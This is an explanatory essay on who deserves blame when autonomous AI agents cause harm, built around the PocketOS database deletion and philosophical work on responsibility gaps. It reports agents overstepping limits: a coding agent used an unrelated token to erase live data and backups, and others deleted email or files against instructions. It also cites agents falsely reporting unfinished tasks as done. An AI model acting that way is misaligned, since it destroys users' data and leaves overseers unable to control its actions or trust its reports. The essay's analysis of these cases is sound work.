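# Allocating blame between autonomous agents and the humans who rely on their outputs

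## What it means to rely on an agent, and who may be blamed when it errs

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through several steps with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text for someone to read, an agent can search files, run code, use login credentials and call outside services. When an agent's mistake hurts someone, blame may fall on the person who relied on the agent, the company that deployed it, the company that built it, the agent itself, or nobody. Philosophers ask who deserves the blame, courts decide who must pay, and psychologists study whom people blame in practice.

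### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

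The agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test version of the software where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a mismatch in login credentials. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an API token, a string of characters that a program uses to prove it has permission to act. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, but it could also be used to delete data. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, which ran without a confirmation step. In nine seconds, the command erased the storage volume that held the live database and the backups stored with it. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

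On Saturday morning, customers came to collect their rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*) before Railway recovered the data from off-site backups. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored everything within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion. If both are right, much of Saturday's trouble came from the delay in starting the recovery, which had nothing to do with the agent.

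The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token carries full authority. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this token had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had not made the right choice obvious. But a narrower token might not have saved PocketOS. The limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where an ordinary token works but not what it can do there, so a token for managing live web domains might still have deleted live data.

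When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it produced a statement listing the rules it had broken. The statement is weak evidence of why the agent acted, though much of the press coverage treated it as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview in which Crane shared his screen, warns that a fluent later explanation may have no causal connection to what happened, and recommends session logs instead. The rule on destructive commands, as the agent quoted it, banned destructive "git" commands, which act on a store of source code. Deleting a storage volume therefore violates the rule's purpose more clearly than its wording.

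Everyone who has told this story has a stake in it. Crane had called a lawyer, Railway had customers to reassure, and ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents. But Crane and Railway agree on the central fact, that nobody told the agent to delete anything.

### The parties

The user is the person who instructs an agent or acts on what it produces. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work or offers it to others, and the developer is the organisation that built the agent or its underlying model. The injured party is whoever suffers the harm. One party can hold several of these roles. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry lists the company as the deployer and, along with its customers, as a harmed party. It lists Cursor, Cursor's maker Anysphere, and Anthropic as developers. Railway appears only through its API, the interface that other programs use to send it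 commands, which is listed among the systems implicated, even though Railway's design choices did much to determine the damage.

| Party | What it did | What it knew | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane and PocketOS (user and deployer) | Set the agent to work, gave it written rules, and left a powerful token in a file it could read | That agents may run destructive commands, since the rules forbade some of them; not, Crane says, that this token could delete data | The agent's access to the token; dependence on backups in the same volume |
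| Cursor (developer of the agent) | Sold the agent and advertised guardrails against destructive actions | That its controls had failed before: Crane cites a bug that a Cursor team member acknowledged in December 2025 | The command itself, by making the agent wait for approval |
| Anthropic (developer of the model) | Supplied the model | Unclear | Possibly the tendency to act on a guess, through training |
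| Railway (host of the data) | Carried out deletions sent through its API at once | That its own dashboard delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, and that agents were using its platform | The immediate loss, through the same delay; some of the outage, through a faster recovery |
| The agent | Found the token and sent the command | It had the rules in its input; whether that amounts to knowing them is a separate dispute | The deletion, by asking first |
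| Rental businesses and their customers (injured parties) | Depended on PocketOS for their bookings | Nothing about the agent or the token | Very little |

The parties took positions on blame early. Cooper described the agent to Leib as a "rogue customer AI", which treats it as PocketOS's responsibility. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and left the question of the model's share of the blame for later.

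### Acting on advice and letting the agent act

Reliance means acting on an agent's output, or letting the agent act, without redoing its work. The two give the user different chances to catch a mistake. Amit Zavery, ServiceNow's president, told Fortune (2026) that a language model gives a recommendation, and might give a different one tomorrow, but an agent that changes a payroll run or grants access to financial systems has to be right, traceable and stoppable every time.

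One example of advice is an email from Cursor's own AI support bot, which based its explanation on a new company policy that, as Fortune reported, did not exist. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions as the news spread. Anyone who received the email could have looked for the policy on Cursor's website, asked for a human, or waited a day. Advice can cause harm only through a human decision, so the user has time to check it, though not always the means. Some American judges have used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the method was a trade secret. They could take as long as they liked over a score and still be unable to tell whether it was sound.

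When the agent acts for itself, that human decision disappears. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data and could do nothing about it. In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw began bulk-deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on (Krebs on Security, 2026). Both were watching the agent, which is oversight in a loose sense, but useful oversight also includes the power to correct or stop the agent, and neither had enough of that power in time.

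The user's real opportunities to check a delegated action therefore come before it starts and after it ends. Beforehand, someone chooses which files, tokens and systems the agent can reach. Afterwards, someone may be able to undo the result. Since the incident, for example, Railway has extended its 48-hour deletion delay to deletions made through the API, which gives customers time to notice a mistake. A designer can also make the agent stop and ask before acting, so that, in principle, it is only giving advice. Blame for following bad advice therefore depends on whether the person should have believed it, while a case against Crane has to rest on his earlier decision to store the token.

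### Cause, blame, compensation and duty

People often say that someone was "responsible" for a harm and leave it open which of several things they mean.

The thinnest meaning is causal. In the simplest sense, an act causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The agent's command passes that test, as do Crane's storing of the token and Railway's choice to run deletions immediately. But so does Crane's decision to host his data with Railway, which nobody would call wrong. The test therefore excludes some people from blame but still includes people for acts that were not wrong.

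Deserving blame requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts share three conditions. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, usually with some control over it; must know of the possible consequences and be able to consider them; and must be free to choose. Crane plainly meets the first and third conditions, but people can dispute whether he meets the second. He says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, but that ignorance excuses him only if he could not reasonably have found out. Many of the commenters ServiceNow quotes rejected the excuse and told him he was responsible for his own system.

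What someone ought to have known also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released a self-copying "worm" onto the early internet, where it spread much faster than he had expected. Hardly anyone had met such a program, so it was debatable whether he had been careless at all, but nobody could offer that excuse today. What people ought to know about agents seems to be changing quickly. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that another coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. A company that gives an agent broad access after two such reports can less reasonably claim to be surprised than PocketOS could in April.

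Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, and someone can be liable without being blameworthy. An employer may have to pay for an employee's careless driving even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver well.

Last, there is the duty to prevent a recurrence, which differs from blame because it concerns future harm. It often falls on whoever can prevent that harm most easily, whatever they did before. Readers tend to confuse this duty with blame. When Railway announced its delay on API deletions, Tom's Hardware read the post as appearing to admit some culpability. Fixing a fault is not by itself an admission, since a blameless company might do the same out of prudence. A better reason to blame Railway is that it already protected customers who clicked a button on its dashboard but had not extended that protection to those whose programs sent the same request.

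A small case shows the difference between all four. Suppose that a clerk at one of the rental businesses that Saturday morning turns away a man whose booking has vanished and gives the last car to someone else. The clerk is a cause of his ruined weekend, but no sensible person would blame her, because she couldn't have known about the booking. Her employer also did nothing wrong, but may well owe him a refund under the rental contract. PocketOS and Railway have had no dealings with him, but the duty to prevent a repeat is mainly theirs because they control the tokens and the backups.

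### Why agents strain ordinary blame

Blame is easiest to assign when one person does one thing and can foresee the result. Technology complicated this long before AI agents. Philosophers speak of the problem of "many hands", where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who was responsible for what. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, contributing to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part. The investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame any single person, since each failing might have been harmless without the others. This does not mean that nobody was at fault, because several people could have acted differently.

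Agents increase the number of parties who may have contributed to an error, because companies assemble them from parts that different firms supply. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, imagines an agent that handles a customer's complaint. The user wants a draft reply, the deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set it to send without confirmation. If the agent discloses private information, no one party's actions would have caused the leak alone. ServiceNow describes the same pattern at PocketOS, where each tool relied on something else to catch mistakes. ServiceNow has reason to stress this gap because it sells a product that it says monitors the whole system, but the sequence of events supports its account.

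Agents also do things that nobody specified. When conventional software deletes a file, some programmer wrote the line that deletes it. No one at PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic or Railway wrote an instruction to erase that volume. Abdelwahab describes an agent as working from an interpretation of its task, and the interpretation can drift. This makes the conditions of control and knowledge both harder to meet, and some philosophers conclude that it creates a "responsibility gap", where a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. The PocketOS case only partly supports that conclusion. No one foresaw this particular deletion, but someone had written a rule against destructive commands, which suggests they had imagined an agent running one. Brinsa adds that the agent never exceeded the access it had been given, although people described it as going rogue. Its use of that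 access was unexpected, but a deployer can limit access without predicting how an agent will use it.

Agents can also act too fast for anyone to review their work. The agent in Fadilpašić's report was deleting more than 400 files a second. Even with a slower agent, a user who tried to check every step would soon be doing the job they had wanted to hand over. Asking for approval at each step helps only while the person is still reading the requests. One Therac-25 operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and so she failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. A user who clicks through an agent's two-hundredth request of the day is in a similar position. If that request is harmful, the record will show that a human approved it, and the user may become what the researcher Madeleine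 Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

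## The argument that nobody can fairly be blamed, and the replies

It seems unfair to blame a user for clicking through an agent's two-hundredth request of the day, because the user had little control over the outcome and little chance of noticing that this request was harmful. Since 2004, some philosophers have argued that autonomous machines will cause more and more harms for which no human had the control and knowledge that blame requires.

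### Control and knowledge

Andreas Matthias introduced the argument in *The responsibility gap*. He holds that a person has control only if she knows the facts surrounding her action, is free to decide, and has suitable alternatives. He imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio. Each signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician sent the commands but could not see or react in time, so nobody blames him and the public bears the cost.

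A person's role can decide which kinds of ignorance excuse her. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI, gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and causes an accident. Not having learned the rule does not excuse her, because anyone who drives has a duty to learn it. Another of the chapter's examples suggests that responsibility comes in degrees. A soldier orders a drone to fire at a man it has identified as a terror suspect, but a manufacturing defect has led it to the wrong man. The chapter suggests that most people would hold the soldier responsible, but less so than if he had used a pistol. Relying on an agent may likewise reduce the blame a person deserves without removing it.

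### Matthias's argument

Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manual describes how the machine will behave, so a user who follows it has control and is responsible for the result. If the machine behaves in some other way, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

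Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting and his company loses money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings by then. The argument behind the example has five steps:

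1. It is fair to blame a person for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over the machine and could predict what it would do.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines cannot predict or control particular actions, because these depend on what the machine has learned from its surroundings.
3. Human supervisors often cannot make up for this, because the machine has information they lack or works too fast for them.
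4. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
5. So there will be a growing number of harms for which it is unfair to blame anyone.

Matthias supports the second step with a history of programming. A programmer who writes every line can find and correct every error. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its maker can only test it and observe how it behaves. A system that learns by trial and error while it works has to make errors to improve. His example for the third step is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. An expert could check each diagnosis, but the program is used because no expert is available.

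Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and concludes that manufacturers cannot fairly be blamed or made liable. The conclusion about liability does not follow, since liability does not require blame. He has since put more emphasis on corporate power. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Sparrow's version for weapons

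Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) describes an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system has full information and a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow goes through the people who might stand trial when an AI is in control.

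The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. Even if they did not, an autonomous system can by definition choose differently from what they intended, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, as an officer does when ordering artillery fire that may land off target. But a shell does not choose where to land, and Sparrow thinks that the more the weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer. A court could not punish the weapon either, because it cannot suffer.

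Matthias wants society to find a way to fill the responsibility gap. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He holds that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for each death in it, since killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin.

Sparrow's argument applies less clearly to systems that already exist. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still much like artillery. The problem he describes arises when a system is too autonomous for its commander to be fairly blamed for what it does, but not autonomous enough to be a moral agent. It is hard to say whether today's agents fall within that range. The PocketOS agent's use of Crane's token was less like artillery than anything a torpedo does, but it in no way resembled the deliberate cruelty in Sparrow's story.

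Sparrow also saw that leaving the last decision to a human would not remove the problem. A fighter pilot may have to act within seconds on a display where software has labelled each aircraft as friend or foe. Unlike most people who receive advice, he has no time to question the labels, so if one is wrong and he fires, he has relied on a judgement he could not check.

### What else can go missing

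Blame is only one of the things people want after a harm. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps, of which Matthias described only the first.

In what has been called a culpability gap, somebody could have avoided the harm, but everyone involved may have a good excuse. For example, the crash of a partly automated car may involve a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers. In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic system and cannot tell the patient the reasons for the diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, officials cannot give citizens the explanations they owe them. Some American states used private contractors' software to allocate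 welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain its mistakes. An active responsibility gap arises before any harm, when the people who build or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or will to do it. One example is a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products' effects on privacy are not her concern.

These gaps can occur separately. Crane never got a trustworthy explanation of why the agent deleted his data, and he would have lacked one even if everyone had agreed on whom to blame. The manager's case may not involve a gap in blame, because if she ought to have thought about privacy, her failure to do so is a reason to blame her.

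John Danaher's 2016 paper *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* added a gap between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves. Danaher thinks the law can deal with compensation fairly easily, by making companies pay without proof of fault or by setting up insurance funds, but that punishment is harder. People who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer, and robots will cause more harm as they do more. But people deserve retributive punishment only if they intended the harm, or were reckless or grossly negligent about it. Robots lack the minds for that, and their makers will often not have expected what the robots learned to do. Danaher thinks any blame the makers do deserve will be too slight to match a death, and that a large team will share it.

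Danaher anticipates the objection that if nobody deserves punishment, then nobody is escaping it, so a believer in deserved punishment has nothing to complain about. He accepts this, but worries that people who want to punish someone will settle on a scapegoat. If he is right, people could be blamed unfairly more often when fewer people deserve blame, and Elish's moral crumple zones are one form this unfair blame could take.

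### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

The usual reply to Matthias's first premise is tracing, the idea that someone who has no control when the harm occurs may still be to blame for an earlier choice that led to it. In the handbook chapter's main example, a driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, and he could not have known that one would come on that journey, but he knew that it might and chose to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to the occupant of a self-driving car.

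This also weakens the second premise. Nobody can predict exactly which mistake a self-driving car will make, but hitting a cyclist is plainly one possibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci challenge the premise differently, by arguing that the problem of many hands is older than machine learning. If so, an agent that stops learning before its release can still create the problem, which is also less new than Matthias thought.

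Sparrow and the handbook chapter both discuss child soldiers, but they draw nearly opposite lessons. Sparrow argues that an officer does not control what a child soldier does, so blaming the officer for all of it risks injustice. In the chapter, the officer is responsible because he armed someone he knew he could not control. The chapter's argument is more convincing, since the lack of control is a large part of what makes arming the child wrong. But it works so well because nobody should give a child a rifle. Many uses of an autonomous agent are sensible, and in those cases the decision to use it may not be wrong.

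The chapter also calls the user the most obvious culprit, which is doubtful because the occupant of a self-driving car usually knows much less about its failures than the company that tested it. Tracing leads to whoever made a careless choice, who could be a developer who released an agent after thin testing, a deployer who gave it too much access, or a user who adopted it without asking how often it was wrong. When the agent only gives advice, the careless choice may be a habit. For example, a doctor who stopped reading scans herself a year ago cannot defend today's mistake by saying that the software's answer seemed certain.

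Matthias's third premise covers only supervision while the machine runs, not earlier precautions such as keeping Crane's token where the agent could not read it. The fourth premise fits planetary exploration and remote diagnosis better than office work, which people can usually do themselves, only more slowly. Sparrow rejects that premise even for weapons. But refusing to use a machine can also harm people. A village without a pathologist may be better off with a cancer program that makes some mistakes, and in that case the people who deploy it have done nothing wrong.

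### A harm after reasonable care

Suppose a housing charity uses an agent to tell tenants how long they have to appeal against eviction. It tests the agent on 2,000 old cases and finds it makes fewer mistakes than the staff did. The agent can only send letters about deadlines, and a caseworker checks one letter in ten. Eight months later, a notice arrives with a combination of dates that appeared in none of the test cases. The agent tells the tenant she has three weeks when she has two, the caseworker doesn't check that letter, and she loses her home.

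Whether the charity could foresee the mistake depends on how one describes it. The charity knew that the agent would eventually get some deadline wrong, because the error rate in tests was low but not zero. It did not know that this notice would cause the mistake. Defenders of tracing use the general description. Matthias insists on the particular one, and says that a statistic about how reliably lifts perform is no guarantee against errors and so does not help with responsibility.

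Blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable to take. Everyone who drives knows that she might kill somebody, but few people would blame a careful driver whose well-maintained tyre bursts, so knowing that harm is possible is not enough. Blame cannot require foreseeing the particular event either, because that would excuse the epileptic driver, who did not know when the seizure would come. His risk was unreasonable if he had frequent seizures and no effective treatment. The charity's risk was reasonable, so tracing the harm back to its choice gives no grounds for blame.

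The handbook chapter partly accepts this. It allows that there may be a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. But it holds that people who knowingly take a risk are responsible when things go wrong, and that would include the charity. It can hold this because it uses "responsible" for anyone who is a rightful candidate for praise or punishment, whether or not either follows. In that sense, every careful driver is responsible for the accidents she has. That sense may be useful, but it is closer to having to answer for a harm than to deserving blame for it.

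Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a reply to Sparrow by Simpson and Müller, who would not be troubled by the charity's case. People accept that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took proper care. Simpson and Müller think society may accept blameless failures by machines too, provided that designers make failures as rare as the technology allows and keep the risk low for each person as well as overall. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because engineers know what proper care for a bridge involves, but lawyers are still arguing about what it involves for AI. Their objection applies to many real deployers. We assumed in the example that the charity took reasonable care, but an actual charity would have few settled standards to compare itself with.

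Unlike the victim of a bridge collapse, the tenant has also lost someone she might have been able to blame. If a caseworker had misread the notice because he was hurrying to get home, she could have blamed him. The charity had good reasons for replacing the caseworker with an agent, but this removed the person most likely to have been at fault.

### Moral luck

Suppose two other charities set up the same agent with no tests or checks. One charity's agent gives a tenant the wrong deadline, and she loses her home. The other charity's agent happens never to receive a difficult notice. People would probably blame the first charity far more, although both charities behaved identically. Philosophers call it moral luck when people judge someone partly by things outside that person's control.

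Moral luck complicates tracing. If the first charity is to blame for deploying an untested agent, so is the second, which made the same choice. Other small companies presumably keep powerful tokens in files their agents can read, and most have not lost a database. Anyone who blames Crane for storing the token should think those companies are careless too. One way to accept this is to separate how careless someone was from how much they have to answer for. The two charities were equally careless, but only one made somebody homeless, so only that one owes a tenant an apology and perhaps a home.

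Luck also affects careful people. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that people who direct an agent through rules written in advance are subject to luck both in whether the agent acts well in each case and in whether the rules cover the cases that come up. Two equally thoughtful people may write different rules and get very different results. On the paper's account, someone whose rules missed a case she could not have been expected to think of has an excuse, and bad luck alone does not make her blameworthy.

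### Doubts that the gap matters

Daniel Tigard denies that there is any responsibility gap, and other philosophers, including Peter Königs and Johannes Himmelreich, doubt that machines create a troubling one. Danaher (2022) summarises Tigard's argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. Either someone can trace the harm to a human being, who is then responsible, or nobody can, and the demand for a culprit was mistaken. This reasoning seems right about blame, since wanting a culprit does not mean that there is one. But it does not show that the tenant has no complaint, since she may still lack an explanation and a home even if she has no one to blame.

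The handbook chapter considers what would be lost if there really were a responsibility gap. It says we hold people responsible to prevent further harm and to show respect for the victim, and argues that we can do both without holding anyone responsible. If hiring software throws out women's applications, a programmer can correct it without anyone being punished. If an autonomous weapon kills a soldier, a funeral can honour his life.

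Both replies leave something out. A programmer can correct the software, but somebody has to want it corrected, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can regularly escape blame will take less care. Whether they do is an empirical question. The funeral is a weaker substitute. Sparrow thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why it happened, and a funeral doesn't tell them either of these things.

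Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp recast the problem as a gap in control, where people lack control they ought to have over a machine. That describes PocketOS well. Crane and Railway could disagree about blame, but both would presumably agree that no agent should have been able to erase the live data and its backups with one command. On this approach, people can also act before any harm occurs, by restoring the control or not using the machine. The approach helps less with the housing charity, which had about as much control as anyone could reasonably expect.

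### Leaving some gaps open

Danaher (2022) goes further than the sceptics and welcomes some gaps. He considers tragic choices, in which moral duties conflict and whoever decides must fail in one of them, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. People facing such a choice may persuade themselves that there is no real conflict, hand the decision to someone else, or decide for themselves and live with the guilt and criticism. Danaher suggests that machines could take over some of these decisions, since they would not suffer for making them, but the benefit depends on people not looking for someone to blame afterwards.

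In an objection that Danaher discusses, Ezio Di Nucci argues that people remain responsible for decisions they delegate. If hospital managers divided the budget between treatments themselves, they would be responsible for the result, and Di Nucci sees no reason why letting a machine divide it should change that. Danaher replies that the choice to delegate is separate and can be blameless, just as two people in a dispute may be right to go to an arbitrator whatever the arbitrator decides. He adds that it was never fair to blame anyone for the outcome of a truly tragic choice, so the managers are not escaping any blame they would have deserved.

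The argument covers very little of what agents get wrong. Danaher limits it to tragic choices and reliable machines, and deleting a rental company's bookings was not a tragic choice. It also leaves open who decides that a choice was tragic, and companies have an interest in the answer. Danaher describes how Facebook, after its systems had let advertisers target antisemites, denied responsibility by pointing to the complexity of its algorithms. Facebook controlled those algorithms and earned money from the advertisements. Danaher agrees that society should prevent this kind of evasion, but an unlucky patient would still find it hard to tell whether a decision had been delegated in good faith or to avoid blame.

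### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Other philosophers want someone to take responsibility even when nobody is to blame. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough rank could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, relies instead on the chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people of different ranks. Danaher considers a similar arrangement for companies, in which senior managers would answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. If everyone knew the rule beforehand, managers could hardly call it unfair, and they would have a reason to add safeguards before releasing a product.

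Agreeing to take responsibility for a robot's actions does not make someone guilty of them. If a general agrees to answer for whatever a thousand robots do, punishing her for an attack she could not have prevented still looks like the injustice that worried Sparrow. There is also no guarantee that anyone will agree to this.

Trystan Goetze argues that the professionals who build a system are so closely connected to what it does that they ought to take responsibility for its harms, even when they are not at fault. The proposal therefore does not depend on volunteers. In an older example from Bernard Williams that helps explain the idea, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but people would think badly of him if he felt no worse about it than a passer-by did. Similarly, the director of the housing charity should probably visit the tenant and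 help her find somewhere to live. The example does not settle how much the director must do, or whether an engineer at the model's developer, who has never heard of the charity, owes the tenant anything.

Maximilian Kiener's account of strict answerability is more exact, and Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, base their 2026 paper on it. Someone who is answerable for a harm owes an explanation to the people it affected. "Strict" means, as in law, that this duty does not depend on fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can be answerable for a harm they could not have foreseen, because they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that they had an earlier opportunity, when they could have taken precautions against harms of that kind. The housing charity had that opportunity and used it well. It therefore owes the tenant an account of what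 it did, and if the account is good, the tenant has no reason to blame it.

Baum and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents. In their main example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour. If she approved each one, she would have no use for the agent, and if she only looked at monthly totals, she would notice problems too late. They propose that most of her oversight should come before and after the agent's work. Beforehand, she writes down what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards, she reviews what it did, including patterns that no single email would reveal, and revises her instructions.

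Suppose an agent declines so many meetings on behalf of the head of a research group that one of her students goes without supervision for weeks. The student is entitled to an explanation even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent ranked his requests so low. If the head of the group wrote careless instructions or never read the agent's records, she can also be blamed. If her instructions were good but the agent did not follow them, the company that provided it must answer for the failure. Sometimes both she and the company must answer in full, because one party's duty to explain does not reduce the other's.

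This is the most practical of the proposals, but it fills the gap only with explanations, so someone who wanted a culprit still has none. Baum and colleagues leave the question of who must pay to others. They admit that the records could become a ritual that makes an organisation look careful without changing what its agents do. The method also takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The records also have to be accurate. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so a person who reads only the agent's own summaries may be checking very little. If no one can meet these demands for a high-risk agent, Baum and colleagues think nobody should deploy it yet.

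The account is also limited to one person supervising one or more agents. It does not yet cover cases where several people share the oversight, where agents negotiate with one another, or where the supervisor is an institution. The last of these limits alone excludes most companies that deploy agents.

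## Whether the agent itself can bear blame

When an agent neglects a student's requests for meetings, Baum and colleagues look to a person or a company, rather than the agent, to explain why. The PocketOS agent did produce text that read like a guilty plea, and surveys suggest that people blame machines, but people's blame doesn't show that a machine can deserve it. Whether the law should let people sue an agent is a separate question, since courts already hear cases against companies and even ships.

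### What an agent would need

Only a moral agent, something that can act for moral reasons, can deserve blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral agency from moral status, which concerns whether others can harm a thing or owe it consideration. A newborn baby has moral status but is not yet a moral agent.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the philosopher Christian List, sets three conditions for an agent to bear responsibility. The agent must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements. It must have the information it needs to make them, or reasonable access to it. It must also have enough control to choose between its options. Other philosophers require more. For Baum and colleagues, answerability requires someone who can give the reasons that justified an action, and Sparrow thinks punishment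 makes sense only for something that can suffer.

The PocketOS agent arguably met List's conditions of information and control. It had the rules in its input, it could have asked what the token did, and nothing forced it to send the command. The dispute is about whether it could make moral judgements, and whether the rules were reasons for it or only more text that influenced its output.

### The case against present systems

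A vending machine can give the right change, but unlike a shopkeeper who does so because cheating is wrong, it doesn't act for a reason. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which surveys the debate, reports that sceptics think current AI systems are like the vending machine, because these systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

Joseph Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) develops this view for language models, arguing that responsibility requires an agent to own its actions and stand by them as commitments. A language model calculates probabilities learned from data and picks among the likely continuations partly at random, and Keshet denies that this randomness amounts to choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and has no stable one of its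 own.

Keshet's appeal to probabilities is the weaker part of the argument. A complete physical description of a human brain might not mention reasons either, yet few people would conclude that humans never act for reasons. The point about commitment is harder to answer. If a person apologises for deleting a database, others can hold her to the apology next week. A new session of the same model may start with no record of the apology or the deletion, so it is unclear what would still deserve the blame.

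### The functionalist case

Functionalists think agency depends on how a system works, whatever it is made of. List argues that agency needs only states that represent the world, states that act as goals, and a capacity to act on both. Brains, computers and well-organised groups of people can all provide these. Moral agency also requires the capacity for moral judgement, and List sees no reason in principle why a computer could not have it. He thinks a being must be conscious to matter morally in its own right, but not to bear responsibility, so his view allows for blaming a machine that is not conscious.

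On this view, an agent can meet some of the requirements partially, as children do. An agent that stops deleting files when someone points out that they belong to a customer is responding to one moral reason. It would be more responsive if it also stopped in unfamiliar situations, without a reminder, and when stopping meant failing at its task. Researchers can test for all of this without settling whether the agent is conscious.

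List thought that the systems of 2021 fell well short. Today's agents can discuss the ethics of deleting a customer's data at length, but that is weak evidence that moral reasons guide what they do. The PocketOS agent's failure is also weak evidence that moral reasons don't guide them, because people break rules they understand too, and those are the people we blame most. A better test would be whether criticism reliably changes an agent's later conduct. Until an agent passes that test, there is little basis for saying it deserves blame.

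### The comparison with companies

Companies are the best precedent for responsibility without a human mind. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but no one bore legal responsibility that seemed proportionate to the disaster. List, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, thinks the company itself should have been held responsible.

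List thinks companies can be responsible because they can have compliance departments and ethics committees that judge what the company may do. Outsiders can also challenge a company with moral reasons and get a justification back, which Pettit calls being "conversable". List suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people. He does not argue that something must be responsible merely because no person is. When a hurricane does great damage and no one is to blame, the hurricane is still not responsible.

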